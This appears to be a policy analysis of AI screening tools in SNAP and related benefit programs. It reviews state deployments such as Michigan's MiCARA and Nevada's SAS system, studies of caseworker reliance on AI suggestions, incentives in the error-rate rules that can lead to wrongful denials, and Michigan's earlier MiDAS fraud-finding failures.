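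Finally, his cost figures cover only review time, not building the tool, connecting it to the state's systems or correcting the errors that reviewers confirm. These omissions matter less because the review costs were generally far below even the smallest cost-sharing bill. A state with $50 million at stake could afford an expensive tool if the tool worked. Chohlas-Wood calls the reliability of AI in finding SNAP errors an open question, and suggests comparing its flags with human assessments of real cases before testing it in reviewers' normal work.

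### Michigan's case reader

Of the systems in use, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) is the closest to the one he proposed. It combines AI with rules-based indicators to find possible errors or inconsistencies before an eligibility specialist approves a case. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the software runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building and using AI models. The model that reads the files can't be identified from the platform's name. The state says that it doesn't use public-facing generative AI to process cases.

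David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, described the tool to a state Senate subcommittee on March 17. He said it had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could have read themselves. He expected it to eventually scan every case before payment and flag those most likely to contain errors. At one point he called these the cases "most likely for fraud", although payment errors are often honest mistakes.

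Published accounts disagree about how many cases the tool's reported savings cover. According to Michigan Public, Knezek said the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 a case. Blake, relaying a report by the news outlet Proof News, links the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 a case.

The $100 figure is more likely to be right. Michigan Public gives both counts and links the dollar total to the smaller one, and a reporter summarizing the testimony could easily have paired the total with the larger count. Blake's account is also further removed from the hearing. The recording of Knezek's testimony would show which figure is correct.

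Neither figure shows how well MiCARA works. The $150,000 consists of potential errors, and the reports don't give the share that specialists confirmed, the amount they corrected, or the period the dollars cover. In a state with an error rate near 10%, a household receiving $350 a month would have an average error of about $35. Michigan may have averaged $100 a case because it selected unusually risky cases, counted several months of benefits at once, or raised many false flags.

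Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. If it wrongly flagged even 2% of the 17,500 cases, specialists would have had to deal with false flags on 350 households in three months. The state could also estimate how many real errors the tool missed by having staff fully review a random sample of unflagged cases.

### The ACLU's questions and the state's position

The ACLU of Michigan requested records about the tool after learning of it from Knezek's testimony. It asked about federal approval and for the state's evidence that the tool works properly. Phil Mayer, a staff attorney, asked whether the tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or those from people whose first language isn't English. He also asked what protects households from having payments wrongly withheld after staff have cleared them. Critics are especially wary because Michigan's earlier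 automated system for unemployment claims wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud.

In March, before the ACLU wrote, department spokesperson Erin Stover told Michigan Advance, in a story Route Fifty republished, that eligibility staff use the tools to flag discrepancies and remain responsible for all case decisions. She also said that only authorized personnel can see applicants' data, and that the department tells applicants it may verify their information through data matching and review. Blake quotes her later statement to Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology" is responsible for every decision.

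These statements address who is accountable but not the questions about accuracy. An overall error rate wouldn't be enough to answer Mayer's question either, because a tool could do well on simple cases in English and poorly on the applications he asked about. The department would need to publish false flags and missed errors separately for those groups.

Michigan also uses optical character recognition, software that converts images of text into data, to enter details from pay stubs. Staff can verify the entries afterward. The state should test this software together with MiCARA, because if both tools misread a smudged figure in the same way, the records would match and the error would not be flagged.

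### Risk scoring in Nevada and West Virginia

Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, according to Blake. The system analyzes the state's SNAP caseload and gives potential errors a risk score, so workers can start with those most likely to be real. SAS, the data company that sells it, says the product can identify errors caused by human mistakes and by fraud.

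The company reports that the system helped Nevada caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months of use. Correcting that amount would lower the payment error rate by about 0.16 percentage points in a state that issues $80 million in benefits a month. This would be a useful start, but few states are close enough to a threshold for that reduction to change their bill.

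The figure also covers only overpayments, although an underpaid household has as much reason to want a correction as the state has to recover an overpayment. An agency that judges a tool by the overpayments it finds may end up adjusting it to look only for overpayments.

Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delayed benefits. Blake's account doesn't explain how the state checked this. The claim would be hard to verify without reviewing some denied cases again and comparing processing times for high- and low-scoring cases.

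West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027, so it can't yet have results from normal use. Nevada and West Virginia together could provide a better test of whether the system reduces errors than either could alone, because they would be using the same software with different staff and policies.

### Florida's rising error rate

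Florida's legislature approved $4 million in 2026 for a vendor to use machine learning to analyze eligibility decisions. The state signed a contract with Executive Information Solutions on September 11, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). WLRN says the effort appears to have had "the opposite effect", because the state's average error rate for the year rose from 14.49% through March to 14.61% through May.

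Those months all came before the contract, so the vendor's software can't have caused the increase, and the figures don't show whether it will help. A useful comparison will need error rates from after the state starts using the software, and rates from similar states or from Florida offices that don't yet have it.

The legislature asked for a vendor capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations". Under the merit-staff rule, the vendor could propose a correction to a household's benefit, but a public employee would have to decide whether to make it.

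Seven Democratic members of Florida's congressional delegation questioned the spending in August, calling AI "relatively unproven" for identifying SNAP errors. They accepted that the state had to act quickly, but current law would postpone Florida's cost sharing until October 2029 if its official error rate for fiscal 2026 is 13.33% or higher.

### New York City and other programs

New York City is using AI to help find mismatches in calculations before someone processes a case, according to Scott French, an official quoted in a news story carried by ArcaMax. The story doesn't say how accurate the system is. Fixed rules can already check arithmetic, so the city would need to show that AI finds mismatches those rules would miss, such as a deduction that doesn't fit the documents.

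States are adopting AI in other safety-net programs, and Axios reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. A tool's results in SNAP would be a poor guide to its performance in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. SNAP errors often concern the size of a monthly payment, while a Medicaid error is more likely to affect whether someone has coverage at all. A Medicaid agency should test a tool on its own cases, including those of people it has refused or removed.

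### States that relied on more staff

Some of the largest recent improvements came from states that added reviewers and changed procedures. The Cato Institute's figures are preliminary; the states reported them, and USDA has not yet verified them.

| State | Error rate, 2025 | Preliminary rate, 2026 | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10.80% | 6.48% | $10.8 million in one-time funding, continuous checks against employers' wage data |
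| Indiana | 9.77% | 6.06% | 65 positions for a central team that reviews cases before payment, alerts for common errors |
| Virginia | 12.32% | 8.64% | An end to accepting households' own word on income and expenses, a $1.7 million consulting contract |

Indiana's team does the work that an AI tool is supposed to make cheaper, so it would be a good benchmark for such a tool. Any tool that reads only the case file can miss a job that the applicant didn't mention, but Arizona's wage checks can find it in data from employers.

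Cato chose these states because they reported the most progress. Each made several changes at once, so the figures don't show which one worked. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia reported lower preliminary rates in 2026, so a state that introduced an AI tool that year would probably have seen its rate fall anyway.

The mix of households has been changing too. SNAP participation fell by 13% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Can We Still Govern?, as states implemented stricter work requirements. If the people who left had more complicated cases than those who stayed, the error rate would fall even if checking did not improve. The rate also excludes wrongful denials, so a state needs to count those separately before crediting a new tool or review team with making its decisions more accurate.

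## How reviewers respond to correct and incorrect suggestions

Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors a tool flagged. In practice, reviewers may dismiss correct flags, which is called underreliance. They may also rely on the tool too much, which is called automation bias. For example, they may accept false flags or approve a case with an obvious mistake because the tool didn't flag it.

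Researchers have measured both failures, though mostly with people who do not decide benefit applications.

### The Los Angeles experiment

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers a 45-question multiple-choice test about California's version of SNAP between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and had about four years of experience on average.

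The team made the questions difficult on purpose. It took common state agency mistakes from SNAP's quality control records, had GPT-4 draft questions about them, and asked former quality control auditors to revise the questions and confirm the answers. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients could.

A randomly chosen control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a scripted chatbot suggestion with every question. The team had collected answers from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question. This let the team set how often the suggestions were right for each caseworker, from 24 of the 45 questions (53%) to all of them.

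| Suggestions | Share correct | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the low-quality suggestions helped, because the caseworkers could answer only about half the questions on their own. High-quality suggestions added just three points over medium-quality ones, and that difference could be due to chance because the medium group had 17 people. Caseworkers took about as long with the suggestions (typically 37 seconds per question) as without them (38 seconds).

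### Following a wrong suggestion

The team had a usable wrong suggestion for 35 questions, so it compared how caseworkers answered those questions with a correct suggestion, a wrong one and none. They got 38% right without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 19% with a wrong one. Random guessing would have scored 20–25%, so the wrong suggestions seem to have led people to wrong answers.

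Incorrect chatbot suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers' accuracy fell by about two-thirds, from 75% unaided to less than 30%. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the pattern was similar for three questions that everyone in the experiment answered. Caseworkers got 58% of those right unaided and 25% after an incorrect suggestion.

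Accuracy was even lower on four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as the one about medical travel. It fell from 33% without a suggestion to 7% with a wrong one. This is worrying for benefit screening, because agencies rely on staff to notice when a general rule doesn't fit the applicant.

The caseworkers had only their own knowledge to judge the chatbot's suggestions by, because the team had asked them not to look anything up and there was no case file to check. A reviewer who can compare a flagged rent with the lease has better evidence that a flag is false, so the results apply more to how people handle policy advice than to how they check a figure against a document.

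### Ignoring a correct suggestion

On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% unaided and 65% when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct, though they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's accuracy when that accuracy reached around 80%, and the gap was wide above 90%.

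The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. Caseworkers said they used about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Those who had often agreed with the chatbot on earlier questions tended to keep agreeing.

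An agency can't fix both failures by telling staff to trust the tool more or to trust it less. With more trust, reviewers would accept more false flags as well as more correct ones, and with less trust they would accept fewer of both. Gosciak and colleagues note that there is little evidence that warnings about a chatbot's limits work, and that these warnings may make people doubt its correct answers too.

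To counter automation bias, an agency can give reviewers a reason to examine a case before they accept the tool's suggestion. It could ask them to record their own answer first in some cases, or show them the evidence against a flag as well as the evidence for it. Reviewers who rely on the tool too little need reasons to believe it when it is right, such as its measured accuracy on that kind of flag. Quoting the policy behind a suggestion could help with both problems, since it lets reviewers check the suggestion. But they have to read the quotation, and 37% of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check in the middle of the test.

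Gosciak and colleagues consider failing to use correct suggestions a much larger problem than following incorrect ones as chatbots improve. Their results support this for the people they tested. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time can mislead someone on only 2% of questions, yet caseworkers given high-quality suggestions still got about 24% wrong. An official who is already right 90% of the time has much less to gain from accepting more suggestions and more to lose from a bad one.

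### 21 points or 40%

The 94 caseworkers who saw suggestions scored 70.4% on average, 21.4 percentage points above the control group's 49.0%. Chen and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment for Nava, put the improvement at 40%. They appear to mean the relative gain, since 21.4 is about 44% of 49.0. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a reader could easily take "40%" to mean a rise from 49% to 89%.

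*Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of the evaluation, attributes the 40% figure to the experiment and a later field pilot together, but only the experiment tested accuracy.

The average also depends on how the researchers assigned the chatbots. More than half of the 94 caseworkers saw suggestions that were at least 96% correct. An agency whose tool is right 60% of the time should expect a gain closer to the low-quality group's 8 points.

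Nava's live chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On the sets of 45 questions that caseworkers took, it would have scored between 76% and 82%. It scored 76% when the team rewrote 89 of the questions without answer options, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. These figures put it near the bottom of the medium-quality range or just below it. The experiment did not measure how much the live chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy. Unlike the scripted suggestions, the live chatbot cites policy documents.

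### From the test to the office

The caseworkers in the experiment advise applicants and do not decide who is eligible. They may cover a dozen programs, while a state's eligibility workers handle fewer and get more training on SNAP. Eligibility workers would probably score above 49% unaided, leaving a tool less room to help. The caseworkers would probably have scored higher too with a manual or search engine, which many use at work. They said only about half the questions resembled situations they see with clients.

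Scripting the suggestions would exaggerate their benefits, because caseworkers didn't have to write a prompt and the correct suggestions were the best available. But choosing the most plausible wrong answers may also have exaggerated the harm.

Nava also tried its live chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues report that about 65% of those with access used it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that took an active part in training and where colleagues supported one another. There were some signs that the chatbot made the work easier to learn and less stressful, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

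Nava PBC gives several reasons people stopped using the chatbot or never started. Some checked clients' benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites, or needed local information it didn't have, such as the location of the nearest shelter. Some worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when Nava had last updated it.

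Staff who don't consult a tool are not always underrelying on it, because some already know the answer. When a tool checks every case automatically, staff also don't have to remember to use it. They may still worry that its rules are outdated, and a reviewer who suspects that the tool is applying last year's income limit has good reason to ignore its flags.

### When a tool helps

A simple calculation shows how accurate a tool must be before it improves reviewers' decisions. It uses four rates:

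- *p* is how often the tool's suggestion is correct.
- *c* is how often reviewers are right after a correct suggestion.
- *i* is how often they are right after an incorrect one.
- *b* is how often they are right without the tool.

With the tool, reviewers see a correct suggestion in a share *p* of cases and an incorrect one in the rest. Their overall accuracy is therefore *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *i*. The tool helps if this is greater than *b*. Provided that reviewers do better after correct suggestions than after incorrect ones, rearranging gives:

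*p* > (*b* − *i*) / (*c* − *i*)

The fraction is the accuracy reviewers lose when the tool is wrong, divided by the difference between their accuracy after correct advice and after incorrect advice.

An experienced official might be right 90% of the time unaided, 95% after a correct suggestion and 30% after an incorrect one. A tool would improve this official's accuracy only if it were right more than (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) of the time, or about 92%. A tool that is right 85% of the time would lower the official's accuracy from 90% to about 85%, and one that is right 95% of the time would raise it to just under 92%.

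The same calculation with the Los Angeles results gives very different thresholds for easy and hard questions.

| | Unaided | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Tool must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | Under 30% | About 80% |
| The imagined official | 90% | 95% | 30% | 92% |

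The thresholds are rough, especially for easy questions, but they suggest that a chatbot as accurate as Nava's could help a lot on hard questions and do little good, or even some harm, on easy ones. An agency could let staff consult such a tool when they are unsure instead of showing its answer every time, but staff who are confident in a wrong answer won't consult it.

Both remedies would also lower the accuracy the tool needs. If better evidence helped the imagined official spot more incorrect suggestions, raising the official's accuracy after an incorrect suggestion from 30% to 60%, the tool would need to be right 86% of the time. If the official instead made better use of correct suggestions, raising accuracy after those from 95% to 98%, the tool would need to be right 88% of the time.

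Screening tools complicate the calculation because leaving an entry unflagged also counts as suggesting that it is correct. A tool that flags almost nothing can still be right most of the time, as in Seattle's plan-review test. An agency should therefore do the calculation separately for entries that contain an error and entries that do not.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without the tool, 80% of the errors it flags and 40% of those it misses. They will then catch more errors with the tool only if it flags more than half of all errors. Suppose also that reviewers leave 97% of correct entries unchanged without the tool, 98% of those it doesn't flag and 80% of those it does. They will then introduce more mistakes with the tool than without it unless it leaves more than 94% of correct entries unflagged.

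The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some are worse than others. An agency that considers wrongful denials much worse than small overpayments should set a higher standard for flags that could lead to such denials. The formula also leaves out time, so a tool that barely improves accuracy may still be worthwhile if it speeds up reviews.

The formula also assumes that *b* is the same whether the tool is right or wrong. If the tool mostly fails on cases that reviewers also find hard, its mistakes do less harm than the formula implies, because reviewers would often have got those cases wrong anyway.

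### Reviewing default judgments

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on work that closely resembles benefit screening. If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company that sued. Court staff first have to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes per case.

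The time pressure seems to matter. The team audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% needed amendment before judgment.

The tool reads the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and looks for passages relevant to each requirement. It then searches the original documents for those passages and discards any it can't find. It marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a reason. The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

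In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

Averaged across the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the tool alone about 93%, and students with the tool about 94%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but on some requirements where it was wrong, unaided students did better than they did. In the Los Angeles caseworker experiment, people using the best chatbots scored about 20 points below the chatbots alone.

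The tool also made students less likely to reject valid cases. For requirements that a company could fix by amending its claim, students correctly accepted 69% of valid cases without the tool and 82% with it. They also caught more cases in which the company had asked for too much money, 61% without the tool and 94% with it, although there were only 18 such cases. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be fewer wrongful denials and fewer payment errors.

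Court staff might gain more or less than the students did. They know the work better, but they have less time, and the students had an explicit checklist that the court's normal process lacks. Unaided students rejected many more defective cases than the court had. The study lasted a single session, and automation bias could grow over months of using a tool that is usually right. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

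### Why citations may help

A citation, like a pay stub shown next to the wage entry, can let a reviewer check a suggestion quickly instead of searching through dozens of pages. The reviewer then has less reason to accept the suggestion blindly or to ignore it.

The results fit this explanation. Errors fell by 47% for the last payment date, 48% for the debtor's address and 62% for the balance owed, which all require searching through the evidence. Reviewers also checked these requirements about 30% faster. The time savings were smaller and not statistically significant for confirming who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and for finding the original agreement, which is usually in one place.

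But the study had no group that saw recommendations without citations. The recommendations alone might have produced much of the gain, since the tool was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement.

An earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe comes closer to separating the two. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to review. Highlighting relevant passages cut review time by 30% without any measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Other research they cite found that people can become more likely to accept a model's mistakes when it explains its reasoning, and less likely to when they are given evidence they can check.

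Citations are less useful when a tool flags something as missing. A flag for incorrect rent can cite the lease, but a flag for missing proof of wages has no page to cite, so the reviewer must either search the file or accept the flag without checking it. Such a flag would be easier to check if the tool listed the documents it examined and how it classified each one. The reviewer could then notice, for example, that it had labeled a pay stub as a bank statement.

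### The Colorado trial

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial that Stanford's RegLab ran with Colorado's labor department. The participants were officials who decide unemployment claims, so they resemble benefit reviewers more closely than nonprofit caseworkers or law students do. The tool drafted follow-up questions for workers who had quit and for their former employers, for example about a worker's safety concerns, but it did not judge claims or flag errors.

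Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Quality assurance staff then compared the adjudicators' questionnaires without knowing which ones the tool had helped to write.

Staff satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the tool worked. All eight adjudicators called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But quality did not measurably improve in the comparisons, and the adjudicators saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be chance. Editing the drafts took up the time saved by generating them.

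Without a control group, a comparison with past work would also have been misleading, because the department could have credited the software with an improvement that its staff achieved without it. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the department's original questionnaires in 54% of comparisons, and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken extra care because they were in a trial.

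Two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questionnaires with it. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues'. The tool might therefore make decisions more consistent between officials, but this evidence comes from only two people, and the team grouped them by what they said about the tool after using it.

Magesh and colleagues found little sign of either automation bias or underreliance. Adjudicators used 22% of drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%. Quality assurance staff also preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. These are good signs, but the researchers did not plant any wrong suggestions. Editing is weaker evidence of careful review than catching a known mistake, because an adjudicator can improve the wording of a question without noticing that it rests on a misread fact.

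### Officials and selective adherence

Reviewers may also trust the tool more in some applicants' cases than in others. An official might accept a false flag about undeclared income more readily if the applicant belongs to a group the official already suspects of cheating. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. They tested for it and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands.

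Researchers tested for automation bias by giving people the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they could have deferred too much to both. The result suggests that any excessive deference is not specific to algorithms, and that a second human reviewer's mistaken note might mislead an official just as a false flag from an AI would.

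The second experiment, with 904 people, did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern.

The timing may explain the difference. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used an algorithm that discriminated against some of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials elsewhere, or the same officials years later, might behave more like the participants in the second experiment.

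The American studies are only partly reassuring on this point. In the Los Angeles experiment, changing a client's age or gender did not significantly affect caseworkers' accuracy, but the researchers did not vary race or ethnicity. Worledge and colleagues changed the names in the court files to suggest different races and genders, and found almost no effect on the tool's accuracy. But they tested the tool alone, so the results don't show whether reviewers would treat its recommendations differently depending on the name.

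An agency could look for selective adherence by comparing how often reviewers accept false flags on applicants from different groups. Comparing all flags would be less informative, because reviewers should accept flags more often in a group where they are more often correct.

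## How decisions shift from staff to the screening tool

A screening tool that only advises may still settle the outcome for many applicants, even when reviewers respond sensibly to every flag they see. It can leave some cases without further review, delay others, prompt requests for documents, make disagreeing with it more work than agreeing, or discourage people from applying at all. Because an official still signs every decision, an agency has to search its records to find out how much the tool determines outcomes.

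### Cases without a flag

When reviewers check only flagged cases, the caseworker's first decision is final in all the others. That isn't always a loss, because states have only ever had enough staff to review some cases before payment. But reviewers who follow flags will mostly find problems the tool can detect, and may miss others, such as an undeclared job, that random checks would occasionally find. Caseworkers may also become less careful if they expect the tool to catch their mistakes.

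SNAP's monthly quality control reviews sample both approved and refused households, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). These reviews already give a state agency most of the data it needs to measure how many errors remain in unflagged cases and what kinds they are. The agency would also need to record whether the tool had flagged each sampled case.

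### Cases that wait

A flagged case waits until someone resolves the flag. If a false flag about rent sits in a queue for 12 days, the household eventually gets the right amount but has to buy food without that money in the meantime. A similar delay may cost a builder extra interest on a loan.

To measure the delay, an agency needs the dates on which the household applied, the tool raised the flag, a reviewer resolved it and the state paid. It can then count how many households with false flags missed the seven-day or 30-day deadline. For a fairer comparison, it can run the tool on last year's files and see how long the cases it would have flagged took without it. Comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones would exaggerate the delay, because complicated cases are flagged more often and take longer anyway.

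### Requests that nobody answers

A flag for a missing document can lead to a letter and, if the household doesn't reply, to a refusal. This is a procedural denial, which means the state refuses the household for not completing a step, without finding it ineligible.

Procedural denials are common even without AI. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, describes a study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East that covers about a decade of one state's records. The state denied 35% of new applications for procedural reasons, almost as many as it approved. At recertification, when households renew their benefits, it denied 32% for procedural reasons.

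Some of these households may have stopped responding because they no longer qualified. But people without earnings had the same high rate of procedural denials at recertification, and their incomes were so low that they were very likely still eligible. The state also refused 65% of people when work requirements were in force, compared with 60% when it had waived them, and procedural denials accounted for the whole difference. The results come from a single state, but they suggest that extra paperwork causes eligible people to lose their benefits.

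A screening tool could add to that paperwork. If it prompted unnecessary document requests to 1,000 eligible households and a fifth didn't reply, 200 could lose their food benefits. Each file would record a caseworker's refusal and correctly state that the document never arrived.

The agency would therefore need to record which flag prompted each document request and which request led to each refusal. It could then check whether the requested document was already in the file or whether the rules required it. It could also look for refused households that reapply within a few months and qualify on the same facts. If many do, the requests are probably keeping eligible people out.

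### The effort of overriding a flag

Suppose a reviewer can accept a flag with one click, but must write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. With 30 cases left that afternoon, the reviewer may accept a flag that looks wrong. The reason would be lack of time, whereas in automation bias the reviewer accepts the flag out of trust in the tool. Asking for a short reason for either decision would reduce the imbalance.

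Staff are not always free to ignore an alert. Code for America's *SNAP Policy Choices That Could Cost States Billions* gives the example of a state that checks wages continuously for Medicaid and runs Medicaid and SNAP on one computer system. The wage data then counts as "known to SNAP", and the caseworker must act on the alert even if the household had no duty to report the change. Whoever decides how often the system checks wages therefore also decides which SNAP cases staff must reopen.

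Agencies can look for this shift by recording how often each reviewer overrides each kind of flag, how long the reviewer takes, and what a second person finds when rechecking a sample of accepted flags. Reviewers should rarely override a tool that is rarely wrong, so a low override rate is not a problem in itself. But if reviewers dismiss 20% of flags on quiet days and 5% on busy ones, workload is probably determining the outcome of some cases. These figures could also matter legally in Europe, because the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly the lender relied on the credit score.

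### Applicants who give up

Honolulu now requires most residential applicants to use CivCheck before they can apply. If a homeowner sees a long list of faults and drops the project without applying, no official considers it and there is no refusal to appeal. Similarly, a SNAP applicant may close the page when a screening tool flags a problem with a photo of a pay stub.

Some people who use the tool and then don't apply make the right choice. Someone planning a house that is too tall for the lot, for example, may save a fee and months of waiting. To distinguish these people from those who might have been approved, the agency would have to keep the tool's logs, match them with later applications, and contact a sample of the people who never applied. A city could also ask its plan reviewers whether they would have approved a sample of the abandoned projects.

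### What the payment error rate leaves out

In SNAP, states have a financial reason not to look hard for people who lose out in these ways, because the payment error rate excludes mistakes in refusing, suspending or ending benefits. Those mistakes count toward a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER).

A high payment error rate can cost a state millions of dollars. According to FRAC (2026), a state whose case and procedural error rate (CAPER) is above the national average must write a corrective action plan, but the 2018 farm bill ended bonuses for states with low rates. Phil Mayer of the ACLU told Michigan Public that he was especially concerned about using AI where there are "incentives to deny the benefits in error".

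Because an underpayment counts as much as an overpayment of the same size, the incentive favors refusing doubtful cases rather than lowering benefits across the board. Suppose a caseworker is 90% sure that a household qualifies for $300 a month. If the household is ineligible, the full $300 counts as an error, so approving it adds an expected $30 a month to the state's errors. Refusing it adds nothing to the payment error rate, even though the household probably qualifies.

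In a hypothetical state, staff approve 800 of 1,000 applications and pay an average of $200 a month. One in five approved households gets $100 too much or too little, with equal numbers of each. Staff also wrongly refuse 20 households. The state then introduces a tool that labels 100 households "likely ineligible" because their cases are complicated. Staff would have approved these households without the tool, but now refuse them all. All 100 were eligible, although 60 would have received the wrong amount.

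| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Households approved | 800 | 700 |
| Benefits paid per month | $160,000 | $140,000 |
| Dollars in error | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment error rate | 10% | 7.1% |
| Households refused | 200 | 300 |
| Households wrongly refused | 20 | 120 |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 10% | 40% |

The state's share of benefit costs under the new scale would fall from 15% to 5%, even though it has not corrected any benefits. If it made no other procedural errors, its CAPER would rise from 10% to 40%.

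Even the CAPER may not show the harm if the state denies people for missing a step. According to FRAC, a denial counts as correct when the applicant couldn't reach a caseworker for the interview. A denial over an unanswered document request could also count as correct if the state followed the procedure for requesting documents. People who give up before applying appear in neither rate.

FRAC argues that the pressure to cut payment errors is already pushing eligible people out of SNAP. It reports that Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026. Arizona was also among the states reporting the most progress on payment errors. The two may be connected, but stricter work requirements also removed people from the program, so the drop doesn't prove that people were wrongly denied. A full review of a sample of Arizona's refusals, including the procedural ones, would be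 better evidence of wrongful denials.

### Reading the 44% figure

The national Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, the latest year available, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. Michigan's rate was 49.83%, a baseline from before the state began using its AI case reader.

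The CAPER is the share of refusals, suspensions and terminations that contain an error, and most eligible households experience none of these actions in a given year. FRAC therefore overstates the problem when it takes a rate above 50% to mean that a state wrongly denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2024) explains that the rate has also covered late actions and faulty notices since fiscal 2012, so a correct refusal with an unclear letter counts as an error. Magesh and colleagues therefore also overstate the problem when they write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

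USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 error rate of 44.5%. The decision was wrong in 17% of cases, the closest available figure to a national rate of wrongful denials. 18% of notices were inaccurate, and 15% were vague or hard to understand.

A state that adopts a screening tool should track wrong decisions separately from total errors. It could lower the total by rewriting its standard letters, even while wrongful denials rose. The letters still matter, because a household that can't tell why it lost its benefits will struggle to appeal.

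### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The system treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, and gave the claimant 10 days to respond, according to Michigan Advance. The state later acknowledged that the system had imposed large fines automatically and that nobody had double-checked its conclusions, Bridge Michigan reported.

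Many of the accusations arose because MiDAS averaged people's income over a quarter instead of looking at individual paychecks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, her wages would average $500 a week over the whole quarter, and she would appear to have been working while she claimed.

Michigan Advance reports that more than 40,000 people faced accusations in the first two years, and the agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them in benefits. Counts vary by source and by whether they refer to people or cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a total of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people.

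In 2016 Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The agency did this review itself, although Michigan Advance attributes it to the state's auditor general.

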